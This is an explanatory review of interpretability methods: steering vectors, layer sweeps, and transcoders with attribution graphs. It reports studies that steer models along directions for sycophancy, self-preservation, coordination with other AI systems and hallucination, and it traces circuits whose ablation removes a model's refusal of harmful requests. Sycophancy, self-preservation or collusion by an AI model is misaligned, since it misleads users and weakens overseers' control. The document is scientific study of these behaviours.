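Each of the ten possible answers belongs to ten pairs of digits. An unrestricted map can therefore relabel every activation with three numbers: "odd" (0 or 1), "half" (0 to 4), and a number from 1 to 10 that distinguishes the pairs with the same answer. To patch "odd", we replace the first number and convert all three numbers back into an activation. The result is always the activation of a real pair whose answer matches the false algorithm's prediction. The interchange intervention accuracy is therefore 100%, although the network only looks up answers in a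 table.

In 2025, researchers argued more generally that a sufficiently flexible non-linear map can align almost any model with almost any algorithm. A perfect score may then reflect the map's flexibility rather than the model's computation. Checking for unnatural activations would not reveal the error in our example, because the network normally produces every patched activation. Testing the map on new inputs can expose simple memorisation. Researchers can also restrict the map in advance, but this requires an assumption about how the model encodes information.

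### Measuring and reducing divergence

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show theoretically and experimentally that standard interventions often move activations away from the model's natural distribution. They call this divergence harmless when it lies in directions that later computation ignores, and "pernicious" when it produces the behaviour through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

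The size of a change doesn't show whether an intervention will mislead. In the toy network, setting the first hidden unit to 1,000 has no effect on the output, but the much smaller change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) opens a new route to it.

Grant and colleagues adapted a training loss that keeps the activations produced by an intervention closer to natural ones. They report that it makes harmful divergence less likely while keeping the interventions informative. But they left open how to tell whether a particular divergence is harmful. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) takes up this question and points out that any answer is hard to test, because nobody knows in advance which interventions in a real network succeed for the right reason.

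Researchers can at least avoid extreme values. Ahmad and colleagues claim a straight-line response only for λ between −1 and 1, because the response levelled off when they pushed the neurons beyond the values they take for the opposite statement. Staying within that range limits how far each neuron moves, but a value that is normal for one neuron can still be abnormal in combination with the rest of the model's activations.

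## What does steering along a direction show about where a behaviour comes from?

Steering adds a direction to a model's activations, often pushing them well outside the range that real prompts produce. Researchers use it to make a model more truthful or less prone to flattery without retraining it, and as evidence about how the model works. Barez and colleagues describe it as a causality test for probes. If moving activations along a probe's direction consistently changes a behaviour, they take that as evidence that the representation influences the behaviour.

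Steering along a direction can change a behaviour even if the model doesn't normally use that direction to produce it. The toy network in the previous section has a unit that is 0 on every input. Adding 2 to that unit raises the output by 4, even though the unit plays no part in the network's ordinary behaviour. Steering works whenever later computation depends on the direction. For the model to use the direction, the activation along it must also vary across real prompts, and that variation must affect the behaviour.

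### Adding a direction and projecting it out

Researchers usually build a steering direction from pairs of examples that differ in the behaviour. To study sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, a pair might contain the same question followed once by the answer that agrees with the user and once by the answer that doesn't. If h⁺ᵢ and h⁻ᵢ are the residual-stream vectors for the two versions of pair i at a chosen layer and token, the difference-in-means direction over N pairs is

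v = (1/N) Σᵢ (h⁺ᵢ − h⁻ᵢ).

To steer, researchers add a multiple of this vector to the residual stream at that layer, often at every token the model generates:

h′ = h + αv.

A positive α pushes the model towards the behaviour and a negative α pushes it away. To remove the direction instead, they project it out. If v̂ is v rescaled to length 1, then v̂ · h is the activation's coordinate along the direction, and

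h′ = h − (v̂ · h)v̂

sets that coordinate to zero and leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged. They can also set the coordinate to any chosen value q with h′ = h + (q − v̂ · h)v̂. For h = (3, 4) and v̂ = (1, 0), adding 2v̂ gives (5, 4), projecting out gives (0, 4), and setting the coordinate to 1 gives (1, 4).

Zero may be an unusual value for the coordinate, which is the same problem that zero ablation has. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, therefore removed only the deviation from the average activation μ:

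h′ = h − ((h − μ) · v̂)v̂.

The direction in that study separates two languages and comes from principal component analysis instead of a difference in means. On Chinese prompts, about 89% of the characters that Qwen 3.5-2B produced were Chinese. Removing the direction in early and middle layers hardly changed that share, but removing it at the last layer lowered it to 17.6% as the model switched to English. Srivastav interprets the result as a fallback to English, not as proof that the model needs this direction to represent language.

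### Choosing a layer and a strength

To find a good setting, researchers run a sweep, which means that they try many combinations of layer and strength and measure the behaviour on validation examples. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, tried 22 layers and five strengths, which took 110 steered runs for each behaviour in each model. The same α can be a large push in one layer and a small one in another, because the typical length of the residual stream changes with depth. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, therefore also reports the relative strength

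η = |α| ‖v‖ / r,

where r is the average length of the stream at that layer without steering.

Sweeps have not revealed a universal steering layer. Srivastav changed the output language in seven models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, but the most effective layers depended on the model, the languages and which language was the target. Switching Qwen 3.5-2B from English to Chinese worked mainly in layers 17 to 23, while the reverse worked over a wider range. Switching from English to Spanish worked in two regions, around layers 5 to 7 and 17 to 21. The direction also mattered, since steering towards Chinese at layer 18 produced 99.4% Chinese characters, compared with 2.7% for a random push of the same size.

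Researchers running a sweep also have to check the quality of the generated text. In all 20 of Srivastav's full-depth sweeps, strong steering in late layers made the output repetitive or otherwise degenerate, typically starting about 75% of the way through the model. On 200 multiple-choice science questions, moderate steering made Qwen reason in Chinese 98% of the time and lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 80.5%. Strong steering produced Chinese every time, but none of the responses contained a valid answer.

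The layer where a probe works best, which many researchers choose for steering, can be a poor place to steer. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) studied emotion in three models that process text, audio and images. The best steering layers were between 48% and 74% of the way through each model, while the best probing layers ranged from 29% to 100%. In Qwen2.5-Omni, adding a "joy" direction at the best probing layer had no more effect than adding a random one. The paper reports that steering in the better region was about 26 times as strong, but this compares adding the direction at four layers with adding it at one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the joy score rose by 0.55 with four layers, by 0.15 with layer 18 alone and by 0.02 with the best probing layer. Steering at layer 18 alone was therefore about seven times as strong as steering at the best probing layer, but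 this ratio is uncertain because the confidence interval for layer 18 just included zero.

*They Infer What You Meant* (2026) reports a similar failure when steering a model's response to a user's intent. A difference-in-means direction at the layer where probing worked best did not steer the model, but the weights of a classifier at a later layer did. Since both the layer and the type of direction changed, the comparison doesn't show which change made steering work.

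Hundia and colleagues found a measure that predicts good layers more reliably. They project the training activations onto the steering direction and compute

d′ = |mean(P⁺) − mean(P⁻)| / √(½(var(P⁺) + var(P⁻))),

where P⁺ and P⁻ are the coordinates of the examples with and without the behaviour. If the averages are 1 and −1 and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4. On multiple-choice questions, steering at the layer with the highest d′ achieved a median of 83% of the best layer's improvement. Trying the top three layers achieved 97%, using 15 runs instead of 110.

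For open-ended answers, the top layer achieved a median of 89% of the best improvement when the direction was built by averaging activations over the whole response, but 33% when it was built from only the last token. These findings may be consistent with the failures of probing, because a probe can use any direction that separates the examples, while d′ measures separation along the direction that will be added. d′ can also keep rising after a probe has reached 100% accuracy and stopped distinguishing between layers.

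A third option is to measure causal effects directly. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) took this approach and chose a window of five neighbouring layers because the effect was spread across them. A layer chosen this way is a good place to intervene, but it may not be the layer that normally computes the behaviour, as with the fact edits that Hase and colleagues studied.

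### How far can researchers steer before capabilities suffer?

In a November 2026 study, Raj used the difference-in-means method to test seven behaviours in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The behaviours were sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, accepting correction, self-preservation, preferring immediate rewards and coordinating with other AI systems. Each model was given two answers to choose from, and the behavioural score was the probability it assigned to the answer showing the behaviour.

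Raj chose the layers in two steps. Raj first compared the scores at α = 1 and α = −1 for every layer to find where they differed most. Raj then tested strengths from −2 to 2 at nine layers around that point and chose the layer with the largest combined gain from steering in both directions. The choice used no information about the model's other capabilities.

| Model | Total layers | Chosen layers | Fraction of depth |
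|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 32 | 11–13 | 0.35–0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 32 | 12–16 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 32 | 13–15 | 0.42–0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 28 | 17–19 | 0.63–0.70 |

Behaviours as different as sycophancy and a preference for immediate rewards had the same or neighbouring best layers in three of the models, though they were four layers apart in Llama 3.1. This suggests that the bands partly reflect where each model is easiest to steer with answers of this kind, rather than where it computes each behaviour.

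With the layer fixed, Raj looked for the most effective steering strength that kept accuracy losses on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. To allow for chance, the lower end of the confidence interval for each change in accuracy had to stay within that limit. Raj then froze the setting and tested it on new questions.

The four models, seven behaviours and two steering directions give 56 combinations. At a budget of 1%, 32 had no usable setting other than zero. Of the remaining 24 settings, 23 still had the intended effect on new questions, but only 9 (37.5%) also stayed within the budget. At 3%, 40 of 55 settings (72.7%) passed both tests. At 5%, the share rose only to 76.8%.

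As Raj acknowledges, the low survival rate at 1% doesn't necessarily mean that steering damaged the models. Two of the benchmarks had 1,500 new questions each. If steering corrected 3% of a model's answers on one of these benchmarks and made another 3% wrong, accuracy would stay the same, but the confidence interval would be too wide to meet the 1% limit.

Raj tested whether the effects depended on the learned directions by comparing them with three controls: random directions of the same length, directions built from the same examples after randomly swapping the two labels within pairs, and random directions scaled to disturb the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the learned directions did. Across 109 settings, the learned directions shifted the behavioural score by an average of 0.124, while the average shift for each control was close to zero.

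These controls make generic disruption an unlikely explanation, but Raj points out that they don't show that the learned direction is a unique mechanistic representation of the behaviour. They can't rule out a dormant direction like the one in the toy network.

The results also depended on what Raj measured. With the settings chosen for the 3% budget, accuracy on school mathematics problems, which the budget did not protect, fell by an average of 10.2 percentage points, although the fall was clear in only 14 of 56 cases. In free-form answers, steering changed sycophancy as expected. Its average score on a scale from 0 to 4 was 1.35 with negative steering, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with positive steering. Hallucination, however, rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 with both negative and positive steering. Steering along the hallucination direction could therefore control which of two answers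 the model chose without controlling how much it invented in free-form answers.

### When steering exceeds natural values

One way to test whether a model uses a direction is to limit the intervention to values that occur on real prompts. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) did this for two published sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B, one more active on entities the model knows and the other on entities it doesn't. Adding the unknown-entity feature's direction at about twice the length of the residual stream raised the share of questions the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%.

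Che and Li then changed the feature only at the entity's last token. Setting it to a high but natural value raised the share by 1.5 percentage points, which was indistinguishable from zero. Setting it to the value used in the published steering, which was higher than any they observed without steering, raised the share by 12.0 points. The strong steering effect is therefore weak evidence of what the feature does in ordinary use.

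The known-entity feature failed a similar test. Asking about an entity by its common name instead of a rare alias raised accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying the whole residual-stream vector from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt raised accuracy by 10.6 points, but copying only the feature's value lowered it by 0.2 points.

They also measured recovery and removal by swapping natural values between matched prompts, and scored each as a fraction of the normal difference in behaviour between the two prompts.

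| Representation | Recovery | Removal |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Known-entity feature, Gemma | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Difference-in-means direction for known and unknown entities, Gemma | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Difference-in-means direction for known and unknown entities, Llama | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| 147 features for subject-verb agreement, Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 |

None of the four results for single features was clearly different from zero. The agreement features show that a representation can pass both tests, but they are a large set spread over several layers of a tiny model. In Llama, restoring the direction's value nearly reproduces the behaviour, but removing it has little effect. Che and Li suggest that other components may compensate for the removal, so this small effect could understate the direction's normal role.

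The result also depends on how the feature values are set. For the agreement features, a method that matched the target values more closely lowered recovery from 0.95 to 0.80. Later layers read the residual stream, which the two methods change differently even when the target values are the same.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) compared steering with natural changes in two larger models, Qwen and Llama. The steering used function vectors, which average the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. Qwen had to put verbs into the past tense and Llama had to translate English into Spanish, but the prompts contained examples with shuffled answers. As a reference, the researchers replaced the last token's vector with the one from a correct prompt, at the steered layer and every later one. Adding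 the function vector at the last token produced 54% of the reference effect in Qwen and 82% in Llama.

The vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural difference between the shuffled and correct prompts. When Shih and colleagues shrank them to that length, the vectors produced less than 2% of the reference effect. Copying the natural activation from a correct prompt at that layer alone also produced less than 2%. In Llama, other vectors of the same length as the full vector had little effect, but in Qwen, three other structured directions worked at least as well as the function vector.

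The steering vector therefore did not recreate the model's natural state at that layer, but it may still produce a state similar to one that the model reaches at a later layer. The researchers intervened at layer 7 or 8, where information about the task may not yet have moved from the examples to the last token. They acknowledge that they tested only one location.

They also describe an edit that does seem to change the information the model uses in its computation. They trained a model to track a state through a series of moves, writing down the current state after each one. One bit of the state depended on the order of the moves. When they flipped the model's internal representation of this bit and left the written text unchanged, the model applied the next move to the edited state 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in another. Random edits of the same kind did this about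 2% of the time. When they changed the next move, the answer changed to match, which would not happen if the edit only pushed the model towards a fixed answer.

A function vector for the same task produced the intended next state 64% of the time, but at most 13% of its squared length lay in the part of the activation that the successful edit used. Two interventions can therefore produce similar answers while changing mostly different parts of the activation.

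Failed steering is also inconclusive. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) found that changing a decodable carry direction at one token and layer was not enough to control a model's answer to an arithmetic problem. According to the paper, the carry could still matter if the model spreads it over several tokens or layers, or represents it non-linearly.

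### Detecting invented entities without controlling the answer

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre et al., 2026) measured the gap between detection and control in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2-2B. The model was asked 50 questions about invented entities, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?", and 50 about real ones. From layer 5 onwards, a probe separated the two groups perfectly (AUROC 1.000), yet the model usually made up an answer when the entity was invented.

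A detection direction and a controlling direction were built from the model's final matrix, which has a row for each token. Each row points in the direction that raises its token's logit. The detection direction is the average row for cautious openings, such as "Unfortunately", minus the average row for confident ones, such as "Paris". The controlling direction is the average row for words that decline to answer, such as "cannot", minus the average row for words such as "Yes".

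The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. Here it was only 0.12, an angle of about 83°. A detector built from the difference in mean activations had a cosine of −0.06 with the controlling direction, and adding it made the model invent more answers. Detection and control were not completely separate, though, because adding the detection direction built from words lowered the rate of invented answers from about 70% to 40%.

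The value of 0.12 may partly reflect the choice of words. The detection direction uses two lists of five words, and the controlling direction uses two lists of four. Both directions favour "I" and oppose "The", while "It" is on opposite sides. If the rows for different words were perpendicular and equally long, the dot product would be (1 + 1 − 1) × 1/5 × 1/4 = 0.05, and the cosine would be

0.05 / √(0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 0.11.

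Real rows are not perpendicular, but the overlap could help explain why the cosine stayed between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models and barely changed after instruction tuning. This doesn't affect the finding from the detector built from activations.

The result was different for output format. When asked for JSON, a structured data format, Gemma always wrapped it in code-block marks. The researchers subtracted the row for those marks from the row for an opening brace. The resulting direction distinguished wrapped answers from clean ones. Adding it in layers 20 to 25 removed the wrapping every time, which none of 100 random directions did.

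Galeone and colleagues tested whether a high cosine between the directions that detect and control a behaviour makes it steerable, and rejected the idea. For format, the two directions coincided only because they were the same vector. A format detector built from activations was nearly perpendicular to the controlling direction, as was the detector for invented entities. Measured the same way, the cosine was near the level expected by chance for both behaviours, so it could not show which one was easy to steer.

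A single angle is also misleading because many directions can detect the same thing. The two detectors for invented entities both separated the groups almost perfectly, yet the cosine between them was only 0.11. The behaviours did differ in how well the *controlling* direction worked as a detector, with an AUROC close to 1 for format and about 0.7 for invented entities. This measure may indicate whether a behaviour can be steered, but two behaviours are too few to establish it as a reliable test.

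The researchers also tried rotating the detection direction by 15° towards the controlling one. On 30 questions about plausible-sounding inventions, such as "Who signed the Treaty of Valmora?", the model declined to answer 60% of the time instead of 13%. But in the small experiment they used to choose the angle, the unrotated detection direction succeeded 17 times out of 20, compared with 18 for the rotated one, so the rotation itself may have contributed little.

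### Circuits that build a direction and circuits that carry its effect

Even if a direction matters on real prompts, the connections that carry a steering effect may differ from those that normally produce the behaviour. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (September 2026) examined both sets of connections for sycophancy and refusal in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*. They divided the model at the layer where they measured a direction's coordinate, v̂ · h. A reconstruction circuit contains edges before that layer that rebuild the coordinate when the rest of the model is corrupted. A transmission circuit contains edges from that layer onwards that carry the effect of steering to the output.

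They ranked edges with EAP-IG, the gradient method from an earlier section, and counted a circuit as faithful if it reproduced at least 85% of the difference between a clean and a corrupted run. They also measured necessity, the share of that difference that disappears when only the circuit is corrupted:

necessity = (M_clean − M_circuit corrupted) / (M_clean − M_corrupted).

For transmission, the "clean" run is the steered one and the "corrupted" run is the unsteered one.

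To find a direction for sycophancy, the researchers gave the model pairs of instructions, one asking for sycophantic answers and the other for non-sycophantic ones. They averaged the layer 20 activations over each set of responses and took the difference. They then steered against this direction on 64 new questions, and another model scored the answers for sycophancy from 0 to 100. A circuit of 2,998 edges, about 4% of the candidates, had a faithfulness of 91.6% and a necessity of 99.7%.

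| Where the steering effect can travel | Sycophancy score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (no steering) | 80.2 |
| Through the whole model | 38.7 |
| Only through the 2,998 edges | 39.4 |
| Only through a random circuit | 79.7 |
| Through everything except the 2,998 edges | 80.0 |
| Through everything except the random circuit | 37.0 |

This is strong evidence about how the steering effect reaches the output. The source of the direction's normal value was much harder to find. The 3,000 highest-ranked edges reproduced 97.9% of that value, but they included edges directly next to the target and did not form complete paths from the input. Such edges can deliver the value without revealing how the model computed it. When the researchers required complete paths, the largest circuit they tested for the response direction had 14,656 edges and a faithfulness of 77.1%, below the 85% criterion. For another sycophancy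 direction, taken from the end of the prompt, a connected circuit with 16,451 edges met the criterion.

The researchers then measured how much of the sycophancy caused by the instructions depends on the response direction. They used stored pairs of sycophantic and normal answers, and defined the model's preference as the average log-probability per token of the sycophantic answer minus that of the normal one. The preference was 0.251 under the sycophantic instruction and −0.146 under the opposite one, so the natural difference was 0.397.

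Next, they ran the model with the sycophantic instruction but replaced some or all of the layer-20 activation vector at each response token with values from the other run. Replacing only the coordinate along the response direction removed 29.73% of the natural difference. Replacing everything except that coordinate removed 48.51%, and replacing the whole vector removed 80.80%. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu warn against adding these percentages, since they come from separate interventions. The remaining 19% may come from later layers, which can still attend to the original instruction in the prompt.

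Almost 30% is a substantial share for a single direction in a space of 3,584 dimensions. The model seems to use the direction, but most of the instruction's effect depends on something else. Circuits traced directly from the instructions to the output also suggest a broader mechanism. Corrupting a circuit of 9,776 edges removed the whole effect, but the circuit alone reproduced only 16.9% of it. Even a circuit of 99,979 edges reproduced only 76.8%. The 2,998 edges that carry steering therefore don't explain how the instruction makes the model sycophantic.

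Refusal looked much more compact. A connected circuit of 699 edges, less than 0.3% of the candidates, reproduced 98.8% of the coordinate along the refusal direction. Ablating 3,000 highly ranked edges eliminated the model's preference for refusing harmful requests, as measured at the end of the prompt, while ablating random circuits hardly changed it. With the 3,000 edges still ablated, restoring only the coordinate along the refusal direction recovered 94.2% of the lost preference. This is good causal evidence that those edges affect the measured preference almost entirely through that one direction.

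Some of the apparent contrast between the 94.2% for refusal and the 29.73% for sycophancy may come from the tests, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The researchers selected the refusal edges for their ability to rebuild the coordinate after an intervention removed the direction itself, which favours a large role for that direction. The sycophancy test started from two natural instructions, which can change many other things in the model. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu caution that the refusal result doesn't show that all natural refusal depends on one dimension.

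## How do transcoders make computation across layers traceable?

The 2,998 edges that carried the sycophancy steering connect large components such as attention heads and MLPs. Such edges show where an effect travels but not what information each component passes on, because a single head or MLP does many unrelated jobs. Sparse features are easier to interpret, so researchers want to trace how features in early layers produce features in later ones. The MLPs in between are the main obstacle, which transcoders help overcome.

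### Why MLPs block the trace

Suppose a sparse autoencoder feature before an MLP is active on Polish surnames, and we want to know how much it contributes to another feature after the MLP. This is hard to work out because the first feature's direction affects thousands of neurons, each neuron applies a nonlinear function, and the second feature usually depends on many neurons.

Even through one neuron, the strength of the connection depends on what else is in the prompt, which makes it hard to trace. For example, a neuron might compute ReLU(p + q − 1), where p is the activation of the surname feature, q is the activation of some other feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If q = 1, raising p from 0 to 1 raises the neuron's output from 0 to 1. If q = 0, the same change in p has no effect.

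Patching and gradients can still measure the connection on a single prompt. But Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) that such a measurement gives little information about how the MLP behaves in general. English surnames might also activate the later feature, and Polish surnames might not activate it on other prompts. Averaging over many prompts doesn't solve this, because the average doesn't show how much the connection matters on any one prompt.

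### Replacing one MLP with sparse features

Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders to do the MLP's job with sparse features. If x is the MLP's input and y its output, a per-layer transcoder (PLT) computes

z = ReLU(Ex + b₁) and ŷ = Dz + b₂,

and training minimises

‖y − ŷ‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

This is the sparse autoencoder's loss with the MLP's output as the target.

Each feature has two vectors. Its encoder vector, a row of E, determines how strongly the feature responds to the MLP's input. Its decoder vector, a column of D, is what the feature adds to the output, multiplied by its activation. Both vectors have the same dimensions as the residual stream, so we can compare what one feature writes with what a later feature reads. If an earlier feature has activation z and decoder vector d, and a later feature at the same token has encoder vector e, the direct contribution is

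z × (d · e).

The activation z depends on the prompt, but d · e depends only on the transcoders' weights. The nonlinearity still exists, but it now sits inside each feature, which adds up all its inputs before applying ReLU once. (The formula leaves out normalisation, which attribution graphs deal with separately.)

The same approach works when an attention head carries information from another token, but the contribution then also depends on how strongly the head attends to that token and on the matrix it applies to what it copies. To build a circuit, Dunefsky and colleagues start from one feature, find the earlier features that contribute most to it, and repeat this for each of those features.

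Researchers can also use the fixed part of the formula to see what a feature responds to without running the model on any text. Multiplying the feature's encoder vector by the embedding of each token in the vocabulary gives that token a score. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests it detects Polish and similar surnames.

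The researchers examined 50 transcoder features and 50 autoencoder features from Pythia-410M, without knowing which were which, to check whether transcoder features are harder to understand. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features. That difference is too small to show that transcoder features are easier to understand, but it gives no sign that they are harder. On models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders also did at least as well as autoencoders at balancing sparsity against the damage from inserting them into the model.

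*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) proposed transcoders for the same purpose at about the same time. It emphasises that once the attention weights are fixed, the connections between features on a given prompt are exactly linear, so tracing them requires no approximation.

### One feature for a chain of near-copies

Per-layer transcoders (PLTs), which each cover only one layer, can produce long, repetitive paths. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which should continue with "Denmark". PLTs trained on an 18-layer Anthropic research model produced a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features.

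These chains may arise because the residual stream vector grows longer with depth in many models. Each block normalises the stream before processing it, so if the vector doubles in length while a concept's contribution stays the same, the concept is half as strong in the next block's input. Later layers therefore have to keep amplifying the concept to maintain its strength.

Ameisen and colleagues avoid much of this repetition with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Its features read from one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For layer l, it computes

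zₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗxₗ) and ŷₗ = D₁→ₗz₁ + D₂→ₗz₂ + … + Dₗ→ₗzₗ,

where JumpReLU sets an activation to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. Features in layers 1, 2 and 3 can all help reconstruct the output of the third MLP. A Copenhagen feature in layer 1 has a separate decoder vector for each later layer, so it can replace the whole chain.

All layers train together on the loss

Σₗ ‖ŷₗ − yₗ‖² + λ Σₗ Σᵢ tanh(c ‖dₗᵢ‖ zₗᵢ),

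where dₗᵢ joins all the decoder vectors of feature i in layer l end to end, and λ and c are constants. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature costs little more than a moderately active one. Including the length of dₗᵢ prevents training from lowering the penalty simply by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder vectors to compensate.

The researchers trained CLTs with 300,000 to 10 million features for the 18-layer model, and with up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model averaged 88 active features per token and had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku averaged 235 and had an error of 21.7%.

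In a demanding test, they replaced every MLP in the 18-layer model at once and ran the resulting replacement model by itself. With the largest CLT, its most likely next token matched the original model's in 50% of cases. The test used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so easy predictions did not inflate the result. A 50% match is fairly impressive because errors in one layer also affect the input to the next. But the replacement model still gave a different answer half the time, and tracing its computation in those cases would not explain the original model's answer.

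Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) matched the original model more often than per-layer transcoders (PLTs) with the same number of features, and their graphs were simpler. In the graphs for a capital-city analogy, the average path length from input to output was 2.3 with the CLT and 3.7 with PLTs. Shorter paths are easier to follow and have fewer places where a missing feature can break the trace, but they can also hide real steps in the original model.

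Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) need more decoder vectors than per-layer transcoders, by a factor of roughly half the model's number of layers. When Ameisen and colleagues trained both with equal compute, CLTs did better on some measures and about the same on others. They estimate that on one H100 GPU, training a CLT with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours, and training one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,844 hours.

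### Building the graph for one prompt

Because the full replacement model often gives a different answer, Ameisen and colleagues trace a *local* replacement model, built separately for each prompt. They run the original model, record its attention weights and the numbers by which normalisation divides the stream, and treat both as constants. At each layer and token, they also add an error term equal to the MLP's true output minus the CLT's reconstruction.

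On that prompt, the local replacement model has exactly the same activations and logits as the original. This is true by construction, so it isn't evidence that the CLT is good. Even with a CLT that had no active features, the two models would match, because the error terms would contain the MLPs' entire output.

The attribution graph represents this model's computation. Its nodes are the token embeddings, the active features at each token, the error terms and the most likely output tokens. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, since nothing in the graph explains where the errors come from. The weight of an edge from a source feature to a target feature is

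A = a Σₗ dₗᵀ Jₗ e.

Here, a is the source's activation, dₗ is its decoder vector for layer l, and e is the target's encoder vector. The matrix Jₗ describes how the frozen attention heads, normalisation and residual connections carry a vector from layer l to the target. The sum covers every layer from the source's layer to the layer before the target's.

For example, suppose a source feature in layer 3 has an activation of 2, and the target feature is in layer 6 at the same token. If we ignore attention and normalisation, Jₗ leaves the decoder vectors unchanged. Suppose the source's decoder vectors for layers 3, 4 and 5 have dot products of 0.3, 0.4 and −0.2 with the target's encoder vector. These sum to 0.5, so the source contributes 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 to the target.

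If the source feature is at an earlier token, its output can reach the target only through attention. Suppose the source feature's activation is 2, a head gives its token an attention weight of 0.25, and the product of the decoder vector, the head's matrix and the encoder vector is 0.8. The contribution through that head is then 2 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.4.

A feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges. If the target in the first example also receives 0.9 from other features and 0.5 from an error node, its total input is 2.4. JumpReLU leaves inputs above its threshold unchanged, so if 2.4 is above the threshold, the feature's activation is also 2.4.

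Each edge is a direct effect, as defined in the first section, and effects that pass through other features appear as paths of several edges. Attribution patching estimates a total effect and approximates the model's nonlinear steps. The edges in the graph are exact only for the local replacement model, in which attention can't change. The next section covers how well they predict the original model's response to an intervention.

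### Pruning millions of edges

With about a hundred active features per token, even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Researchers therefore keep only the nodes and edges that most influence the output.

To calculate influence, they take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges entering each node so that they sum to 1. The influence of a path is the product of its rescaled edges, and the influence of one node on another is the sum over all paths between them. If the matrix A contains the rescaled edges, this sum is

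A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix.

Suppose an output token receives an edge of 3 from feature X and −1 from feature Y. After rescaling, these become 0.75 and 0.25. If half of X's input comes from a token embedding and half from an error node, while all of Y's input comes from the embedding, the embedding's influence on the output is

0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.625.

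The error node has the remaining 0.375. The share that traces back to the input tokens, 0.625, is called the replacement score. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that comes from something other than errors, weighted by the node's influence. In this example, the shares are 1 for the output, 0.5 for X and 1 for Y, with weights of 1, 0.75 and 0.25, so the completeness score is about 0.81. It is higher than the replacement score because it counts the step from X to the output as explained, even though half of X's own input is unexplained.

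By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by 20%. It also cuts the number of edges by a factor of about 500. The table shows how the node threshold affects one graph.

| Influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness score |
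|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

They chose the thresholds by hand to keep the graphs readable, and other researchers use slightly different ones. For instance, *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) keeps 95% of the edge influence.

"Explained behaviour" here means influence within the graph, not the share of a logit difference that the remaining nodes would reproduce if the rest of the model were ablated. Because the influence calculation takes absolute values, a feature that opposes the answer counts as much as one that supports it, and two paths can both look influential even if their effects cancel.

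The scores help explain why cross-layer features are useful. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which continues with "telephone", CLTs and PLTs had similar completeness scores of 0.80 and 0.78, but their replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37. Errors can enter at more points along a longer path. If 20% of the input at every step came from errors, a path with two steps would retain 0.8² = 64% of its influence, while a path with four would retain 41%.

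Researchers from five organisations have since replicated parts of this work on smaller open models. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, who introduce the results, took part. In GPT-2, CLTs generally had better replacement scores than PLTs with the same number of parameters, though not dramatically. The replications also showed that a more accurate transcoder doesn't necessarily give a better graph. Adding a direct linear connection from a PLT's input to its output reduced the reconstruction error but did not significantly improve the replacement score. In another experiment, further training reduced the divergence between the replacement model's predictions and the original's from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705.

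### How the model completes an invented acronym

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the method with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". The organisation doesn't exist, so the model can't have memorised its acronym.

The graph has three main paths, one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word connect, through attention heads, to features at the end of the prompt that promote the word's first letter in the right position (labelled "say D_", "say _A" and so on). These letter features feed into features for "say DA_" and "say DAG", which raise the logit of "DAG". Most of these combining features are in layer 13 or later.

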